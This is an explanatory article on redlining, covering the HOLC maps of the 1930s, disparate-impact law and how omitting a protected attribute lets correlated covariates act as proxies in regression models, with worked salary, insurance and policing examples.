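# Redlining through proxy variables in regression models

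## Redlining, protected groups and regression

Redlining is the practice of refusing or limiting loans, insurance and other financial services in particular neighbourhoods, usually ones whose residents are poor or belong to a racial minority. The word comes from American housing finance, but since about 2010 statisticians and computer scientists have also used it for an effect in prediction formulas. Suppose a lender fits a formula to its past loans and leaves race out. The predictions can still be less favourable to Black applicants on average, even if nobody intended this, because address, schooling and credit history differ between the groups and the formula uses those differences partly as a stand-in for race.

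### The maps of the 1930s

In 1933, as mortgage defaults rose, the US government set up the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), which bought troubled mortgages from lenders and refinanced them on easier terms. From 1935 HOLC also surveyed more than 200 cities and used the judgement of local real estate professionals to map each neighbourhood by lending risk, with the riskiest in red. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2021) reports that almost all the Black residents of these cities lived in red areas, as did half the white residents of the major ones.

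Johnson, Foster and Stine (2016), in *Impartial Predictive Modeling*, reproduce the map of Birmingham, Alabama, to make a statistical point. A bank that rejects every application from the poorly graded areas needs to know only an applicant's address, not their race, but it still rejects most Black applicants because most Black families live in those areas. Johnson and colleagues call this "race blind". The phrase fits the bank's rule better than it fits the map, because the people who graded Birmingham recorded race openly. The map's legend, transcribed in Bhamwiki's *1935 housing map* (2014), runs from green for "Best" through blue and yellow to red for "Hazardous", with a separate grey for "Negro Concentration". DocsTeach's *Redlining Map Birmingham Alabama* explains that assessors considered a neighbourhood's population as well as its housing quality, sale prices and rents. A lender could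 then act on a colour and leave race out of its own files.

Researchers dispute whether lenders used these maps that way. The historian Kenneth Jackson brought the maps to notice in the 1980s. According to the older account, which began with him, they guided HOLC itself, private lenders and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), founded in 1934 to insure private lenders' mortgages. Fishback and colleagues tested this account using county land records, because the FHA had destroyed its own records of where it insured mortgages. They traced over 16,000 loans in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro, placed each one on the HOLC map and matched borrowers to the census.

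HOLC lent widely in the areas it later coloured red, and it had made 90 percent of its loans before the mapping began. In Greensboro, Black borrowers received 21.5 percent of HOLC loans and made up 22.9 percent of homeowners. The FHA, by contrast, insured one loan to a Black borrower in Greensboro, a city with about 1,300 Black homeowners, none in Peoria and 25 in Baltimore. It had excluded the same neighbourhoods from the start, at least two years before HOLC finished its maps of these cities, and the pattern barely changed afterwards. The FHA had its own block-by-block data and an underwriting manual that advised against insuring in areas that were, or might become, racially mixed. Eleven of the Black homeowners with FHA loans in Baltimore lived in Morgan Park, a well-off suburban development whose deeds barred white occupants. This suggests that the FHA judged the neighbourhood as much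 as the applicant.

Fishback and colleagues studied only three cities, which they chose because the land records were online. Still, HOLC's maps cannot have influenced loans made before the maps existed.

The evidence on private lenders is thinner and more sharply disputed. The National Archives' guide to the maps states that HOLC never gave any to private interests. One lender wrote to a HOLC official about hoping to "borrow" a map when the official was not looking. The historian Amy Hillier takes the letter as a sign that HOLC forbade sharing, while the economist Daniel Aaronson and colleagues take it as a sign that sharing went on. Planetizen's *Rethinking Redlining* goes further than Hillier and denies that there is any evidence that the maps decided a single loan. Reaves, Newton and colleagues (2026), in *How the Federal Home Loan Bank Board Shared Home Owners' Loan Corporation Maps*,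 argue instead that HOLC's parent body passed the maps on and knew how mortgage lenders would use them. Their co-author Lawrence Brown had earlier drawn attention, in The Metropole's *Pair HOLC Maps with FHA Maps to Tell a More Complete Story* (2023), to an August 1936 article in the parent body's journal on using such maps to guide lending. The disagreement depends largely on what counts as sharing. Fishback and colleagues accept that the parent body spread the technique of mapping, but distinguish this from handing over the maps.

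In *The Roots of Redlining*, Winling and Michney (2021) think it is misguided to look for a single party to blame. They trace the grading methods to a network of academics, real estate professionals and officials around the economist Richard T. Ely in the 1920s, and conclude that government and private redlining were the same.

Fishback, LaVoice, Shertzer and Walsh (2023) estimate that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4 to 20 percent of the concentration of Black households in the lowest-rated zones. They conclude that the lines mostly followed existing conditions. If they are right, an assessor who ignored race and graded only buildings and prices would still have put most Black families in the worst zones.

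The word "redlining" is probably newer than the HOLC maps. Metropolitics' *Before Redlining and Beyond* credits it to John McKnight, a regional director of the US Commission on Civil Rights who worked in Chicago with Martin Luther King's staff. Planetizen also traces it to Chicago activists, in the late 1960s, while the Chicago History Museum traces it to HOLC in the 1930s. The later date fits better with Winling and Michney's report that activists were already fighting lending discrimination, and blaming the banks for it, before Jackson found the maps.

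### What a regression does

A linear regression is a formula that predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of other quantities:

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + u

In this formula, y is the outcome, such as the loss on a loan. The x's are the covariates, the facts about an applicant used to make the prediction. The b's are the coefficients, and u is the error, the part of the outcome that the formula misses. The coefficients are usually found by least squares, which uses past cases with known outcomes and chooses the b's that minimize the sum of the squared errors. The resulting errors average zero and are uncorrelated with every covariate in the formula, but they may be correlated with variables left out of it.

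An invented example makes the coefficients easier to read. A lender predicts its loss, in dollars per $1,000 lent, from years of schooling x and a group label s, which is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else. The fit gives

predicted loss = 60 − 3x + 8s

An applicant with 12 years of schooling has a predicted loss of $24 if s = 0 and $32 if s = 1. The 8 is the difference between the groups at equal schooling, and the −3 is the difference that one more year of schooling makes within a group. Statisticians call each of these an effect "holding the others fixed". Both describe differences between people in the data, and it does not follow that sending someone back to school for a year would cut their expected loss by $3. A causal reading is even harder to justify for race, and Johnson and colleagues warn that treating a protected attribute as a cause is "fraught with difficulties".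 Adding income to the formula will also generally change the −3, because it will then describe the difference between people who have equal incomes as well.

Fitting and predicting are separate steps, and they can use different inputs. Fitting uses data on past borrowers, whose losses the lender knows, to produce the numbers 60, −3 and 8. Predicting puts a new applicant's details into the finished formula to estimate a loss that nobody knows yet.

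To get a formula without s, the lender can fit the full regression, on both schooling and the label, and then drop the label when it predicts. (Just deleting 8s would lower the average prediction, so Johnson and colleagues first centre the variables by subtracting each one's average.) Or it can fit a restricted regression, which never includes the label. Both formulas use only schooling, but they differ when schooling and group are correlated, because the schooling coefficient in the restricted regression then includes part of the label's effect.

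Neither route makes the groups' average predictions equal. If members of the first group have two years less schooling on average, their average predicted loss is $6 higher even when the coefficient on schooling stays at −3. Some people would accept that difference as fair because schooling helps predict losses in this example, while others would ask why the groups' schooling differs.

### Treatment and impact

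A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law forbids using as a basis for certain decisions. American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment is direct or intended discrimination, in which a decision-maker treats people differently because of the attribute. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral procedure produces widely different outcomes for different groups. In the example, charging the extra $8 would be disparate treatment, while the $6 that comes through schooling could at most be disparate impact.

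The second doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Duke Power had required job applicants to have high school diplomas and take intelligence tests. Both requirements were largely correlated with race, and the court stopped the company from using them even though its rule did not mention race. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) interpret the ruling to mean that using an attribute and using proxies with the same effect are functionally equivalent. The court has resisted any fixed formula for how large a difference is too large. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses a rule of thumb, the 80 percent rule, which Feldman and colleagues turn into a definition. A procedure has disparate impact if the rate at which the disadvantaged group gets the good outcome, divided by the rate for the other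 group, is 0.8 or less. If an employer hires 30 percent of Black applicants and 50 percent of white ones, the ratio is 0.6 and the procedure fails. The employer can still defend the procedure by showing a business necessity for it.

European Union law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute, and it does not require intent. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

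Companies responded by deleting the group label from their data because a claim of direct discrimination is hard to sustain against a formula that doesn't include race. Anyone can check that race is absent by reading the list of inputs. Johnson and colleagues describe removing race before fitting the model as a legal requirement, and they cite several earlier authors who doubted that it was enough.

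They begin their own objection by defining a prediction as indifferent to the label if changing only a person's label leaves the prediction the same. Any formula fitted without the label passes this test, as does the bank's policy of refusing everyone in one part of Birmingham. The test is therefore too weak to catch redlining. Some people would also find it too strict, because it rules out affirmative action, which many think fairness demands.

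Deleting the label also creates a practical problem, because checking whether a formula treats groups differently on average requires knowing who belongs to which group. Johnson and colleagues argue that any correction requires the same information. A lender that never collects race is well protected against a charge of disparate treatment but cannot directly check itself for disparate impact.

### How data miners took over the word

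Computer scientists ran into the problem when they trained classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as "grant" and "refuse", on records of discriminatory past decisions. Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer observed in 2010 that deleting the sensitive attribute did not stop the classifier from discriminating, because correlated attributes let it reproduce the old pattern. They called this the "red-lining effect". They measured discrimination as the average prediction for one group minus the average for the other. Johnson and colleagues object that this score counts every difference as discrimination, including any part that legitimate covariates such as credit history would explain. In the schooling example, it would count the whole $6 as discrimination.

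Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) approached the problem from privacy research in *Fairness Through Awareness* and called it redundant encoding. It occurs when a decision-maker replaces an explicit test for group membership with one that is, in practice, essentially equivalent. They cite redlining as a well-known example. Redundant encoding defeats what they call "fairness through blindness", the idea that ignoring race or sex is enough. Their main worry was online data. They argue that deleting the fields for sex and sexual interest from a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that a man is gay, and they point to an informal study that inferred men's orientation from that of their male friends. Such an encoding can have an effect even if the user, the advertising network and the advertiser are all unaware of it.

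The two ideas overlap but are not the same. Redundant encoding, as Dwork and colleagues define it, requires the remaining data to reveal group membership almost completely, as months of browsing history might. The effect in a regression is a matter of degree. Years of schooling predict a person's race poorly, but a restricted regression will still attribute part of the label's effect to schooling.

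The statistical use of "redlining" also drops the housing term's reference to lenders' reasons. Dwork and colleagues borrow their definition from the *Encyclopedia of Chicago*, where lenders avoid a neighbourhood "generally because its residents are people of color or are poor". In a least-squares regression, the redlining effect appears whenever the covariates are correlated with the group label and the groups' outcomes differ in a way the covariates do not account for.

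## How leaving out the group label changes the other coefficients

When a regression leaves out a variable that helps to predict the outcome, the other coefficients can shift. Statistics textbooks call this shift omitted variable bias and give an exact formula for it. In *Using sensitive personal data may be necessary for avoiding discrimination*, Žliobaitė and Custers (2016) adapted the textbook derivation to discrimination. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, describe proxy discrimination as the case of omitted variable bias in which the missing variable is the protected attribute.

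### Deriving the formula

Suppose that outcomes follow the rule

y = b₀ + b₁x + βs + e

Here β is the difference between the groups at equal x, and e is noise uncorrelated with x and s. An analyst leaves out the group label s and regresses y on the covariate x alone. With one covariate, the least-squares slope is

slope = Cov(x, y) / Var(x)

The covariance Cov(x, y) measures how far x and y rise and fall together, and the variance Var(x) measures how widely x is spread. The next step is to put the rule for y into the covariance, which then splits into four terms. The constant b₀ contributes nothing, because it never varies. The term b₁x contributes b₁Var(x), the term βs contributes β Cov(x, s), and the noise contributes nothing except by chance. Dividing by Var(x) gives

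slope = b₁ + Δ, where Δ = β Cov(x, s) / Var(x)

A least-squares line always passes through the averages of the data, so the intercept has to change as well:

intercept = b₀ + β s̄ − Δ x̄

The bars stand for averages. (Žliobaitė and Custers' published intercept lacks the term β s̄. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, includes it.)

The ratio Cov(x, s) / Var(x) is the slope from a regression of the label s on the covariate x. If s is 0 or 1, the ratio is the change in the expected share of group members for each extra unit of x. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, use this regression to derive the formula. They write s = α₀ + αx + v, substitute it into the rule for y and collect the terms in x, which gives a slope of b₁ + βα. They interpret b₁ as the covariate's predictive value within a group and βα as the part that is purely a proxy for the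 label.

The excess Δ is zero only if β = 0 or x is uncorrelated with s. If β = 0, people with equal x have equal expected outcomes whatever their group, so the label has no effect for the slope on x to absorb. If x is uncorrelated with s, the slope absorbs none of the label's effect, however large that effect is. In every other case, the excess remains even with more data. A larger sample makes the estimates of the covariance and variance more precise, so the estimated slope converges to b₁ + Δ.

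"Bias" here means a departure from the within-group slope b₁ and does not imply that the restricted regression predicts badly. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* that, among the prices an insurer can calculate without the label, the one with the smallest average squared error contains this excess. A company that may not use the label and cares only about accuracy therefore has a reason to keep the excess.

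The formula also does not depend on why β, the group label's coefficient in the full regression, differs from zero. Huang and Hooker require the protected attribute to have a causal effect on the price, but the formula does not. β could reflect prejudice, as when employers pay one group less for the same work, or relevant facts that nobody recorded. Yang and Dobbie recount that Virginia's sentencing commission found race highly predictive of reoffending but left it out of its risk tool, believing it was "standing in" for things that are hard to measure, such as economic deprivation and poor schools. The tool kept employment status and prior record. If these are correlated with race, their coefficients absorb part of race's coefficient, whether it reflects prejudice or unrecorded facts.

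### Several covariates

With more than one covariate, Johnson and colleagues give the corresponding formula for each coefficient:

restricted coefficient on xⱼ = full coefficient on xⱼ + λⱼβ

The λ's are the coefficients in an auxiliary regression that predicts the label from all the covariates. Each λⱼ is the change in the predicted label when xⱼ rises by one unit and the other covariates stay fixed.

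It is hard to tell from simple correlations which coefficients change when race is left out. Suppose that address predicts race, and that schooling adds nothing to the prediction once address is known. Leaving out race then changes the coefficient on address but not the one on schooling, even though schooling and race are correlated. A covariate that is uncorrelated with race can also take on part of race's effect if it improves the prediction of race from address. All the coefficients stay the same only if β, the coefficient on race, is zero or if no covariate is correlated with race.

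### Ten salaries

Žliobaitė illustrates the formula with an invented society in which employers set monthly pay by the rule

salary = 1000 + 100 × education − 500 × ethnicity

Education is in years, and ethnicity is 1 for immigrants and 0 for natives. The data cover ten people. The five immigrants have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 years of education, and the five natives have 1, 6, 7, 9 and 10. Their salaries follow the rule exactly, so a full regression recovers all three numbers. A data scientist who wants to recommend salaries without considering ethnicity fits the restricted regression instead and gets

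salary = 602 + 128 × education

The formula accounts for both numbers. Education averages 5.3 years and has a variance of 11.61. Its covariance with ethnicity is −0.65, because the immigrants average 4 years and the natives 6.6. The excess slope is therefore −500 × (−0.65) / 11.61, or 28. Put another way, each extra year of education lowers the expected share of immigrants by 5.6 percentage points, and 5.6 percent of the 500 penalty is 28. The intercept falls by 398. Of this, 250 is the immigrants' penalty averaged over all ten people, and 148 offsets the steeper slope so that average predicted pay stays the same.

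Comparing the restricted rule with a fair rule shows who loses. Žliobaitė's fair rule keeps the 100 per year of education and replaces the ethnicity term with a constant that is the same for everyone. If the constant is the average penalty of 250, total pay does not change and the rule becomes 750 + 100 × education. Calling this rule fair assumes that education is a legitimate reason to pay people differently.

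| Person | Employers' rule, with ethnicity | Restricted regression | Fair rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant, 1 year of education | 600 | 730 | 850 |
| Native, 1 year | 1100 | 730 | 850 |
| Immigrant, 10 years | 1500 | 1882 | 1750 |
| Native, 10 years | 2000 | 1882 | 1750 |

Under the restricted regression, anyone with one year of education gets 120 less than under the fair rule, and anyone with ten years gets 132 more. The two rules give the same amount at the average of 5.3 years, so everyone with less education than that loses. That includes four of the five immigrants but only one of the five natives. The native with one year of education loses as much as the immigrant with one year, and the immigrant with ten years gains. The ethnic effect appears only in the averages, where immigrants get 1114 instead of 1150 and natives get 1446 instead of 1410.

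Žliobaitė writes that the restricted rule rewards highly educated people more than they deserve. This is true compared with the fair rule in the table, but not compared with the rule that employers apply to natives, 1000 + 100 × education. Under the rule for natives, all ten people are underpaid, including those with ten years of education, who get 1882 instead of 2000.

### The restricted prediction as a guess about the group

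The omitted variable formula applies to linear regressions, but there is a more general version that covers any model. The best prediction from the covariates alone is an average of the full predictions for each group, weighted by how common each group is among people with those covariates:

prediction(x) = prediction(x, s = 1) × P(s = 1 given x) + prediction(x, s = 0) × P(s = 0 given x)

The result is the same as if someone had estimated each person's probability of belonging to the group and then averaged the two groups' predictions, weighted by that probability. Lindholm and colleagues stress that this inference is implicit. Nobody has to estimate the probabilities, and the company needs no data on group membership.

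The example is a small, invented health insurance portfolio. Women who smoke made 32 claims on 133 policies (0.241 per policy), and women who do not smoke made 28 on 131 (0.214). Men who smoke made 4 claims on 24 policies (0.167), and men who do not smoke made 48 on 301 (0.159). Smoking therefore makes little difference within each sex, while women claim considerably more than men. An insurer that ignores sex divides all smokers' claims by all smokers' policies and gets 0.229, against 0.176 for non-smokers.

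Most of that difference comes from sex. Women hold 85 percent of the smokers' policies and 30 percent of the non-smokers', so the smokers' rate mainly reflects women's claims. If the insurer used the same mix of women and men for both groups (the label-averaged prediction), the rates would be 0.200 for smokers and 0.184 for non-smokers. The extra charge for smoking would fall from 0.053 claims per policy to 0.016, because about 70 percent of the original charge was in effect a charge for probably being a woman.

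Johnson and colleagues' invented loan data show the same effect. Among applicants with little education, 50 percent of one group default and 40 percent of the other, and three quarters of these applicants belong to the first group. Without the label, the predicted default rate for all of them is 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 40, or 47.5 percent. Among highly educated applicants, the rates are 20 and 10 percent, but only a quarter belong to the first group, so the prediction is 12.5 percent. The difference between the education levels is therefore 35 points without the label, compared with 30 points within each group.

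A straight-line regression can also get the group shares wrong. In the salary example, it predicts a salary of 730 for someone with one year of education. That is 1100 minus 74 percent of the immigrants' penalty, as if the person had a 74 percent chance of being an immigrant. The actual share is 50 percent, since one of the two people with one year of education is an immigrant. A more flexible model that predicted the average salary at each level of education would get this share right, and its prediction for both people would be 850. But it would also predict 700 for the person with two years of education and 1600 for the person with six, exactly what the discriminatory rule gave them. The gap between natives' and immigrants' average predicted salaries would be 560, compared with 333 under the straight line.

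Ten people are too few to fit such a model, but a flexible model fitted to a large dataset with many covariates can come close to the same result for good statistical reasons. *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) warns that broad information about customers may make the protected attribute easy to infer. If the covariates reveal the group completely, deleting the label leaves each person's restricted prediction equal to their full prediction. Dwork and colleagues called this extreme case redundant encoding.

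### Does leaving out the label amplify discrimination?

Žliobaitė concludes that in most realistic cases, removing the label is "likely to amplify discrimination". The salary example supports the claim that leaving out the label is worse than a fair rule, but not that it is worse than using the label openly. Natives earn 760 more than immigrants on average when the rule includes ethnicity, 333 more when the regression omits it, and 260 more under the fair rule. Omitting ethnicity therefore removes 427 of the 500 that the penalty adds to the gap, and the other 73 remains because education acts as a proxy.

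Yang and Dobbie's court example shows the same pattern. They invent 100 defendants, half of them Black and half white, and predict who will miss a court date. Eight in ten Black defendants have a criminal record, compared with three in ten white defendants. With race in the regression, a record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted risk and being Black adds 33.0. Without race, a record adds 70.7 points. The average predicted risk is 80 percent for Black defendants and 20 percent for white defendants when race is included. Their coefficients imply averages of about 68 and 32 percent when race is simply left out. Under a race-neutral rule, the averages are 64 and 37 percent.

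| Example | Measure | Label used | Label left out | Label's effect equalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries (Žliobaitė) | Natives' average pay minus immigrants' | 760 | 333 | 260 |
| Missed court dates (Yang and Dobbie) | Black defendants' average risk minus white defendants' | 60 points | 35 points | 27 points |
| Loan defaults (Johnson and colleagues) | Difference in groups' average risk | 25 points | 17 points | 15 points |
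| Health insurance (Lindholm and colleagues) | Women's share of total premiums | 53.6% | 47.8% | 45.7% |

The order is the same in all four examples. For the three group gaps, this order always holds in a least-squares regression where the label shifts everyone's outcome by the same amount, with the gap without the label between the other two. Correlated covariates can restore some or all of β, but never more.

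The right comparison depends on the question. A legislator deciding whether a ban on using race has helped at all should compare leaving race out with using it openly, and here the ban does help. A defendant would more reasonably compare leaving race out with the fair rule. Using race openly is not a realistic alternative, since none of the eight widely used criminal justice tools that Yang and Dobbie reviewed includes it.

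The ordering can fail if a covariate's relationship to the outcome differs between groups. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) constructs a lending example in which the same characteristic indicates a good borrower in one group and a bad borrower in the other. A bank that knows the group can identify the good borrowers and lends to half of each group. Without the label, it cannot tell good borrowers from bad, so lending becomes too risky, and both groups and the bank end up worse off. No single β describes both groups, so the formula above does not apply.

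Omitting the protected attribute has had mixed results on real data. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested this in four policy settings. The models became somewhat fairer in school crowdfunding and in predicting student outcomes, but disparities remained in both, and accuracy fell moderately for student outcomes. Omission made no difference in housing safety. In a programme for inmates' mental health, the models became slightly less fair on average without race. These results are evidence against relying on omission, but they do not show that it usually makes models less fair.

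*Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) reports that linear models without the protected attribute still made unfair predictions in three datasets, which covered intensive care patients, crime in US communities and law students' grades. It judges fairness by demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. The fair salary rule would also fail this test because of its gap of 260, so the result does not show how much of the unfairness came from omitting the label.

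### When the signs differ

In the salary example, immigrants have less education and also face a pay penalty, so β and the covariance are both negative. Their product is positive, and the value of education looks too high. If the two have opposite signs, it looks too low. Suppose the immigrants and natives in Žliobaitė's table exchanged their years of education, while the penalty for immigrants stayed at 500. The covariance would become +0.65, and the restricted regression would give

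salary = 898 + 72 × education

Immigrants would now earn 187 more than natives on average under the restricted rule, because they are better educated. Under the fair rule they would earn 260 more, so they would still lose 73 relative to natives, as before. An auditor who looked only for lower average pay among immigrants would miss this loss. The loss always falls on the group that β disadvantages, whatever the sign of the covariance, because the covariance enters twice, first in the excess slope and again in the difference between the groups' average education.

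(What counts is how Δ compares with b₁. If more of a covariate lowers the prediction, as schooling lowers a predicted loss, then b₁ is negative and it is opposite signs of β and the covariance that exaggerate the covariate's effect.)

Lindholm and colleagues describe the same masking in insurance. If smoking were less common among women, who claim more, a price that ignored sex would understate the risk of smoking. It can even reverse the sign of the smoking effect. If the four claim rates in their example stayed the same but women held 30 percent of the smokers' policies and 85 percent of the non-smokers', smokers would average 0.189 claims per policy and non-smokers 0.205. An insurer that ignored sex would then charge smokers less, although smokers of either sex claim more than non-smokers of the same sex.

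When the signs are opposite, leaving out ethnicity can also widen the gap between the groups' averages. With the exchanged education levels and a penalty of 250 instead of 500, a rule that used ethnicity would put immigrants just 10 ahead on average, because their extra education would almost cancel the penalty. Leaving ethnicity out would put them 224 ahead. Calders and Verwer's discrimination score counts any difference in averages, so it would show a large increase in discrimination in the immigrants' favour. However, the immigrants would still be underpaid, because the fair rule would put them 260 ahead.

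## What makes a covariate a proxy

When the coefficient on education in a restricted regression includes part of the effect of ethnicity, many people would call education a proxy for ethnicity, but they do not all mean the same thing by "proxy". Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compared the definitions. Some depend on whether a covariate could predict the group, some on whether the model uses the covariate, and others on why the model uses it. A regulator who bans proxies therefore bans different formulas under each definition.

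### Correlation with the group

The simplest definition of a proxy is any covariate correlated with the protected attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) still uses this definition, with names on a résumé and browsing histories as examples. Anyone with the group labels can check for this correlation without seeing the model.

If any correlation with race makes a covariate a proxy, nearly every covariate qualifies, because, as Tschantz points out, most variables of interest are at least weakly correlated with race. Requiring a minimum correlation helps less than it seems to, because the strength of the correlation depends on the population. A covariate might be uncorrelated with race worldwide, strongly correlated in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta, and an employer's program might run mostly in Atlanta.

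A covariate can be strongly correlated with race without being a proxy for it. Tschantz imagines a doctor's model that predicts sickle cell anaemia from a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin allele. The test result is correlated with race because the allele is. But the allele determines who gets the disease, so it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race, however strong the correlation.

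*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) nevertheless defends a definition based on a covariate's overall relationship to the group. It objects to a Federal Reserve definition under which a covariate is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its association with the group. Under that definition, the answer depends on the prediction task, so the same zip code could be a proxy in one model and not in another. The objection is fair for someone who has to screen a dataset before anyone has chosen an outcome. But someone judging a finished formula needs to consider the outcome to distinguish the sickle cell test from a real proxy.

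### Predictive because of the group

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define proxy discrimination as a kind of disparate impact in which the practice is useful to the firm "at least in part" because of the disparate impact itself. A bank discriminates this way on purpose when it refuses to serve Black neighbourhoods in order to avoid Black customers. A firm can also do so unknowingly if the protected attribute predicts something the firm cares about and the firm's other data do not capture that information more directly.

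Their example is a life insurer whose program charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Membership is a proxy for genes, because members are more likely than other people to come from affected families. Membership would probably stop predicting claims once the insurer controlled for genetic risk. It is probably not a proxy for race, even if the surcharge falls mainly on African Americans. It would predict claims just as well after controlling for race, if factors such as income and access to health care explain any racial differences in life expectancy.

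In the omitted variable formula, Δ is the part of a slope that comes from the missing label. Δ is the whole slope when the missing label is genes and zero when it is race. "At least in part" covers the cases in between, such as education in Žliobaitė's salary example, where Δ is 28 out of a slope of 128.

Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, objects that Prince and Schwarcz's definition misses unintentional redlining. Suppose a bank's program does not use race but uses zip codes to predict who will repay, and so excludes Black and Latino borrowers disproportionately. Hellman concludes that zip code would not count as a proxy, because it is also correlated with wealth and income and would still predict repayment after controlling for race. This conclusion assumes that all of zip code's predictive power must come from its correlation with race, but the definition requires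 only that some of it does. The objection does hold if race adds nothing once wealth and income are in the regression. Δ is then zero and zip code is not a proxy for race, yet the bank still turns down more Black and Latino applicants.

The definition suggests fitting the regression with and without the label to see whether the covariate's coefficient shrinks, a test Tschantz traces back to a Federal Trade Commission report. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) gives an invented example in which a change of surname and the number of joint bank accounts each explain half the variation in a bank's default risk. When a statistician adds marital status, neither explains any of it, because both had been proxies for divorce.

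Tschantz considers two identical variables that predict the outcome. Ridge regression, a variant of least squares that penalizes large coefficients, gives each variable a coefficient of 0.5 when the model includes both, and gives either one a coefficient of 1 when the model includes only that one. An auditor who treats either variable as the protected attribute will find that the other is its proxy. Lasso regression, whose penalty pushes some coefficients to zero, may drop either variable. Only knowledge of the subject can show which variable is a proxy for the other.

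An auditor has to look for coefficients that rise as well as ones that shrink. In the version of the salary example where immigrants are better educated than natives, adding ethnicity to the regression raises the coefficient on education.

### Associated with the group and influential in the model

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, do not use the outcome to identify proxies. They search the finished model for an intermediate result that is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also influences the model's output.

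Suppose two zip codes are mostly white and two are mostly Black. A bank that lends only in the white ones is in effect working out who is white, and the result of that step is a proxy for race. A bank that lends in one white and one Black zip code uses the same data but computes nothing that predicts race. A third bank favours the white zip codes and hides this by also making offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and would probably decline. Its offers don't correlate with race, but an auditor who reads its program will still find the step that sorts people by race.

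Datta and colleagues do not treat every such proxy as wrongful. They have human experts judge which ones are, and design their method around those judgements.

Their measures suit programs that sort people into classes. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapted the idea to a fitted regression:

ŷ = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

They define a component of this model as any sum that keeps a fraction of each term:

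P = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂ + … + aₙbₙxₙ, with every a between 0 and 1

The fractions are there because all of one term plus half of another may track the group more closely than either term alone or the two in full. Each component then gets two scores:

association = Cov(P, s)² / (Var(P) Var(s))

influence = Var(P) / Var(ŷ)

Association is the squared correlation between the component P and the group label, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Influence is the variance of P divided by the variance of the model's predictions. The variance of P reflects how much the predictions depend on it, because replacing each person's P with that of a randomly chosen other person would produce an average squared change in the predictions of twice that variance. The whole model has an influence of 1, but a component can have an influence above 1 if other terms in the model cancel part of it.

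A model has (ε, δ)-proxy use if at least one component has an association of ε or more and an influence of δ or more. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05, since an association of 0.05 already corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22.

The whole model counts as one of its own components. Its association with the protected attribute s equals the squared gap between the groups' average predictions, multiplied by Var(s) / Var(ŷ), so any such gap is proxy use at some value of ε.

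The method finds the parts of a formula that sort people by group, but its scores do not show whether the coefficients of those parts contain any of the group label's effect. In the salary example, education in the restricted regression has an association of 0.15 with ethnicity and an influence of 1. Žliobaitė's fair rule removes ethnicity's share of the coefficient but gets the same scores, because with a single covariate neither score depends on the size of the coefficient. The sickle cell test would also qualify as a proxy.

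### Searching for the strongest proxy

A regression has infinitely many components, so nobody can check them one by one. Yeom and colleagues instead solve an optimization problem:

maximize Var(P), subject to 0 ≤ aᵢ ≤ 1 for every i and Cov(P, s) ≥ √(ε Var(P) Var(s))

They solve it once as written and once with the sign of the covariance reversed, to catch components that are negatively correlated with the label. The model has proxy use if and only if at least one of the two solutions has an influence of at least δ.

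Maximizing a variance is hard for standard solvers, which sometimes stop early. The fallback is to maximize a simpler quantity, the sum of the terms' standard deviations, each multiplied by its fraction a. This sum is never smaller than the standard deviation of P, so the model is free of proxies if the maximum sum is below the threshold, but a sum above the threshold may be a false alarm.

The search can also exempt one input whose use is justified, since the law allows some disparate impact. If x₁ is exempt, a proxy is excused if it stops being a proxy once x₁ is taken out and if its association with the group exceeds that of x₁ alone by less than a set tolerance. The second condition is needed because a covariate that is uncorrelated with race may still reveal race exactly when combined with x₁.

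### Two policing datasets

Yeom and colleagues first tried the search on Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which the city's police used to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator. The data covered 398,684 people, of whom 290,085 had complete records and were listed as Black or white and as male or female. The scoring formula was not available, so they fitted a regression to the scores using the same eight inputs, including age, earlier arrests for violent offences and gang membership. The regression explained about 80 percent of the variance in the scores.

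| Minimum association with race (ε) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest influence found | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0 |

The influential components were only weakly associated with race, and the proxies for gender were weaker still. Gang membership was the input most closely associated with both. When the researchers exempted it as a plausible cause of violence, the strongest association with race among the remaining components was below 0.033, down from over 0.06. They conclude that much of the proxy use came from that one input. This is reassuring only if the police recorded gang membership fairly, which the method cannot check. The fitted regression also left a fifth of the variation in the real scores unexplained.

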